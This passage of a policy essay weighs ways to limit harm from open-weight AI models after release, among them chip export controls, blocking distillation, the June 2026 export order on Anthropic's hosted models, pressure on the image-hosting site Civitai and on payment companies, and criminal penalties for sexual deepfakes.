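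The rule does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. Everyone who downloaded the model can keep using it, and a single server falls far below the threshold even if a Chinese company rents it. The rule also doesn't cover a fraudster in Ohio. Chip rules therefore mainly affect future models, not copies people already have.

Critics doubt that the rules do even that. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open models. Neither observation shows how narrow the gap would have been without controls. The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI are better evidence that computing power matters, because they concern particular companies' plans.

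Chip controls could also make models easier for everyone to run at home, because a developer that is short of chips has more reason to design efficient ones. Some armed groups similarly ended up with longer-range drones after they began building their own. It isn't clear that scarcity caused GLM-5.4's design, since developers everywhere want lower costs, but regulators should watch how much hardware new open models need as well as how often they appear.

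### Cutting off distillation

Companies with the strongest hosted models have some influence over what future open models can do. Distillation becomes harder if these companies stop other developers from collecting their models' answers in bulk. There are only a few such companies, and they can see every request and close any account, so this point of control meets more of the five conditions than most.

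Distillation is hard to recognise from one account's activity. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, as many as a busy programmer might send. A company therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions or shared payment details.

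The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese AI development. One unnamed source said they were part of the reason GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, missed its planned November release. A single source can't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused, but the claim is plausible, because developers who can't train on another model's answers have to replace them using human labour or their own computing power.

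Blocking distillation from closed models becomes less effective as open models improve, because a developer can run a published model privately and train on its answers without anyone noticing. Blocking therefore protects only the abilities that no open model has yet. Those may well be the most dangerous ones, so delaying their spread could still be valuable.

If a hosted model refuses to explain dangerous virology, a model trained on its answers can't learn the explanation from them, though it might still learn the subject from other texts. Companies therefore have a reason to apply their strictest filters to bulk users, even if no individual request looks alarming.

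### Why export law mostly leaves published weights alone

American export rules cover software and technology as well as goods, but they generally exempt anything already published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information. There is also little practical point in requiring a licence to send someone abroad a file that anyone can download.

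The Biden administration kept the exemption in January 2025 when it created an export category for model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. There is now no export category specifically for model weights, open or closed.

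The government can take particular files out of the exemption. For example, the Commerce Department still requires a licence to post gun files that can go straight into a 3D printer. It could write a similar rule for models that test above a certain level of danger, but the rule would have to apply before publication and would face a First Amendment challenge. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their customers, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

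Export law may also apply to a model's output. According to another article in Just Security, leading models can probably generate technical information that arms and dual-use export rules already control, whatever happens to the weights. With a hosted model, regulators can at least ask the company to stop giving such answers. If someone runs a model at home and sends its answers abroad, there is no hosting company to ask, so officials would have to catch the sender.

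### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide.

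The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk, but the government's letter gave no details of the threat that outsiders could check.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It dropped the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, and users began to regain access the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new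 models to test before release and agreed to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is probably only part of the explanation. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published the day after the order, was several months behind the best closed models, so it wasn't a full substitute. The shutdown also cut off a very large number of legitimate users, and the government won commitments that gave it a reason to relent.

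Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. Z.AI can't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. They are more convincing about customers, who now know that an American hosted model can disappear without warning. A business that can't accept that risk has a good reason to choose a model it can download, so a control on hosted models may increase demand for open ones.

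The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied to all foreigners. The department would also have to show that answering a prompt "releases" the technology, although the user never sees the weights. Officials might argue that it does, because access lets users distill the model. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

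Giving a foreigner access to model weights would probably count as a release of technology under export law. That law therefore fits weights best while the developer keeps them private, since they are exempt once public. The government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, but its authority to do so is uncertain.

### Options for restricting Chinese models

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. On the evidence above, chips and large data centres are the strongest candidates, because American law already covers them and refusing a licence can stop a delivery. Access to the strongest hosted models is the next best candidate, since distillation depends on it, but Congress would need to clarify the law. Websites that host copies of a published model are poor targets, because the exemption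 applies and other sites can offer the same file.

American export law doesn't govern a Chinese company's decision to publish a model it developed in China. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that China's government would force its developers to become more closed, as Webster notes, but the releases have continued. Officials in Washington have therefore looked for ways to restrict the models from the American side.

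According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as an argument about trade. The motive affects which models a rule would cover. A ban on distilled models would cover a harmless writing assistant made that way but exempt a dangerous model trained without distillation.

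The US government can cut off a developer's American supplies. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on its list of restricted foreign companies in January 2025, but Z.AI later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The government could also bar American businesses from using or hosting the models. Harvard Law Review notes that an existing executive order on foreign information technology targets imports, so it might provide the authority. Copies would still be available abroad, as with other bans.

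In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes subjecting Chinese models to the same mandatory safety tests as all others. Of these options, only this one depends on how dangerous a model is. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the government to drop export controls that fail and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

### Hosting sites, payment companies and sexual images

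Control after publication is best documented for image models that produce sexual pictures of real people. Anyone can download a general image model and add a small file that teaches it to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 of these files, mostly on the hosting site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the files depicted women. Making a new one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

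In the spring of 2025, payment companies began pressing Civitai to change its rules. The site tightened its limits on extreme sexual content in April, but its card processor still withdrew in May. On 23 May Civitai banned models and images depicting real people, whether sexual or not. It cited new American and European laws and said potential new payment partners required the change. The payment companies therefore seem to have achieved quickly what years of complaints had not, though the new laws may have contributed.

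The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face, a much larger hosting site, had more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai. Users had organised an effort to preserve them. Thousands of models were therefore still available within two months of the main site's ban. Comparing the 5,000 with the 35,000 in the Oxford count doesn't show how many disappeared, because the two counts cover different sets of files and neither includes private copies.

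Hosting sites can recognise harm more easily in a file that only reproduces one woman's face than in a general-purpose model. The file has a narrow use, and the woman can say whether she agreed to it. If she didn't, the site can remove the file without affecting anyone who uses the general image model. Civitai's ban went further and also removed files made for parody or with the subject's consent. A rule based on consent would be fairer but would require someone to check each case.

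Card payments pass through a small number of networks and processors, so pressure on them can change a site's behaviour worldwide. But this only works if the site needs the money. Civitai could still take some other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency, and someone who already has the files pays nothing to use them. No judge reviews a payment company's decision to drop a customer, and the company needn't publish its criteria or hear an appeal. The safeguards that *Freedman* requires when an official stops speech don't apply to a private company acting on its own.

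Websites that "undress" people in photographs depend even more on outside suppliers, because they run the models for customers who lack the skill to do it themselves. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 of these sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. A few large companies could therefore disrupt much of this business at once, even if every model the sites use is public.

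### Punishing misuse and limiting the damage

Governments can also regulate what people do, whichever model they use. *Responsibility follows control* compares this with road safety, where the maker has to build a safe car, the driver needs a licence, and a bar may be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk. The comparison is useful because it divides responsibility among several parties. It fits open models less well in one respect, since nobody can require people to pass a test before they use a model they have downloaded.

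American law on sexual images applies to both the person who posts them and the website. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a fake one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, a 2025 law makes it a crime to create such an image, even if nobody publishes it.

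These rules work fairly well for published images because the victim can usually see the harm and report it. They are less effective against someone who keeps the images private or threatens to send them to the victim's family. Fast removal can also encourage platforms to delete lawful images without much checking. Requiring complainants to identify the image and sign a statement reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

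Criminal penalties are less effective at deterring some other kinds of misuse. A ransomware gang may live in a country that won't extradite its members, and punishment after a deliberate epidemic would come too late for the victims. Punishing someone caught preparing either crime would still make sense. Prosecutors can already use laws on unauthorised access and biological weapons, without having to prove which model the suspect used.

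Governments sometimes punish possession of a tool as well as the harmful act. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess or distribute an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. A test based on the tool's design suits models adapted to a single illegal use and leaves general image models alone, although prosecutors and defendants may disagree about what a modified model was designed to do.

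Defences reduce the harm someone can do after every other control has failed. A security fix protects software users against attackers with open models, closed models or no model at all. Better hospital ventilation can slow the spread of an infection, whether natural or deliberate. This makes defences valuable even if the threat from AI turns out to be small. But they cost money, protect only the people who use them, and may take years to be widely adopted.

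### Hidden channels and casual users

People who oppose restrictions on hosting argue that users move somewhere less visible. The Civitai case partly supports this. Researchers could count the models and victims could find them when they were on one public site, but after a ban, copies may circulate in private groups that neither can see. Police may lose useful evidence, and a fall in the number of visible files will overstate how much misuse has stopped.

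Supporters reply that inconvenience still deters people who aren't very determined. That is plausible for sexual images, because many offenders act on impulse and have little technical skill. In May 2025 the largest website for sexual deepfake videos closed, and its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. Some of its users surely went elsewhere, but anyone who had relied on the site for instructions or ready-made videos had to find another source.

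How much a ban achieves depends on who does most of the harm. In an invented example, 950 casual users make two fake images each and 50 committed users make 100 each. If a ban stops 80 per cent of the casual users and none of the committed ones, the number of offenders falls by 76 per cent but the number of images falls by only 22 per cent. The ban would still be worthwhile if the casual users mostly target classmates and colleagues, because far fewer people would be at risk from someone they know.

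The same ban would be much less useful against biological attacks. A single committed person could do most of the damage, so stopping hundreds of curious people might hardly reduce the risk. Regulators also lose more when such a person moves to a hidden channel, because they lose the chance to see a suspicious request to a hosted service, which might have been their best warning.

### Where to act against each kind of harm

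The best place to intervene depends on what has to happen between a model's answer and the harm.

| Harm | Most useful | Also useful | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Controls on DNA and dangerous samples | Filters on hosted services; disease surveillance and vaccines | Payment bans on model sites |
| Bombs and armed drones | Controls on explosives and munitions | Reports of suspicious purchases; defences at likely targets | Removing copies of a model |
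| Sexual images of real people | Duties on platforms, hosts and "undressing" sites | Criminal penalties; pressure from payment companies | Chip controls |
| Cyberattack | Faster security fixes and stronger defences | Filters on hosted services; delays to stronger open models | Payment bans on model sites |

Biological misuse offers the most promising physical step to control, because an attacker with perfect advice still needs living material or DNA. Screening DNA synthesis orders can block that step even if the advice came from a private copy of a model. Screening should therefore take priority over further controls on copies of public models, but it needs support from other measures because people can obtain some organisms without ordering them.

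Most bombs and armed drones still require explosives, whatever a model can explain. Under the European rules on explosives precursors, sellers can check buyers without knowing anything about AI. A drone that only observes a target may contain no restricted material, so protection at the target matters more.

A home computer can produce sexual images without any special material, so chip controls would be almost useless. However, the images have an audience or a victim and usually pass through a large platform, where victims can complain if the law makes the platform respond. Payment companies should play only a supporting role, because they can't judge consent and may also remove lawful material.

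Cyber misuse is the hardest to control after publication. The attacker may need only a model, a rented server and an internet connection, which legitimate security researchers need too. Chip rules and limits on distillation can delay the next open model, but the delay helps only if companies use it to fix their systems. Some targets can also protect themselves physically. A hospital with backups that aren't connected to its network can restore its records after an attack, and a water company with manual valves can keep working while its computers are down.
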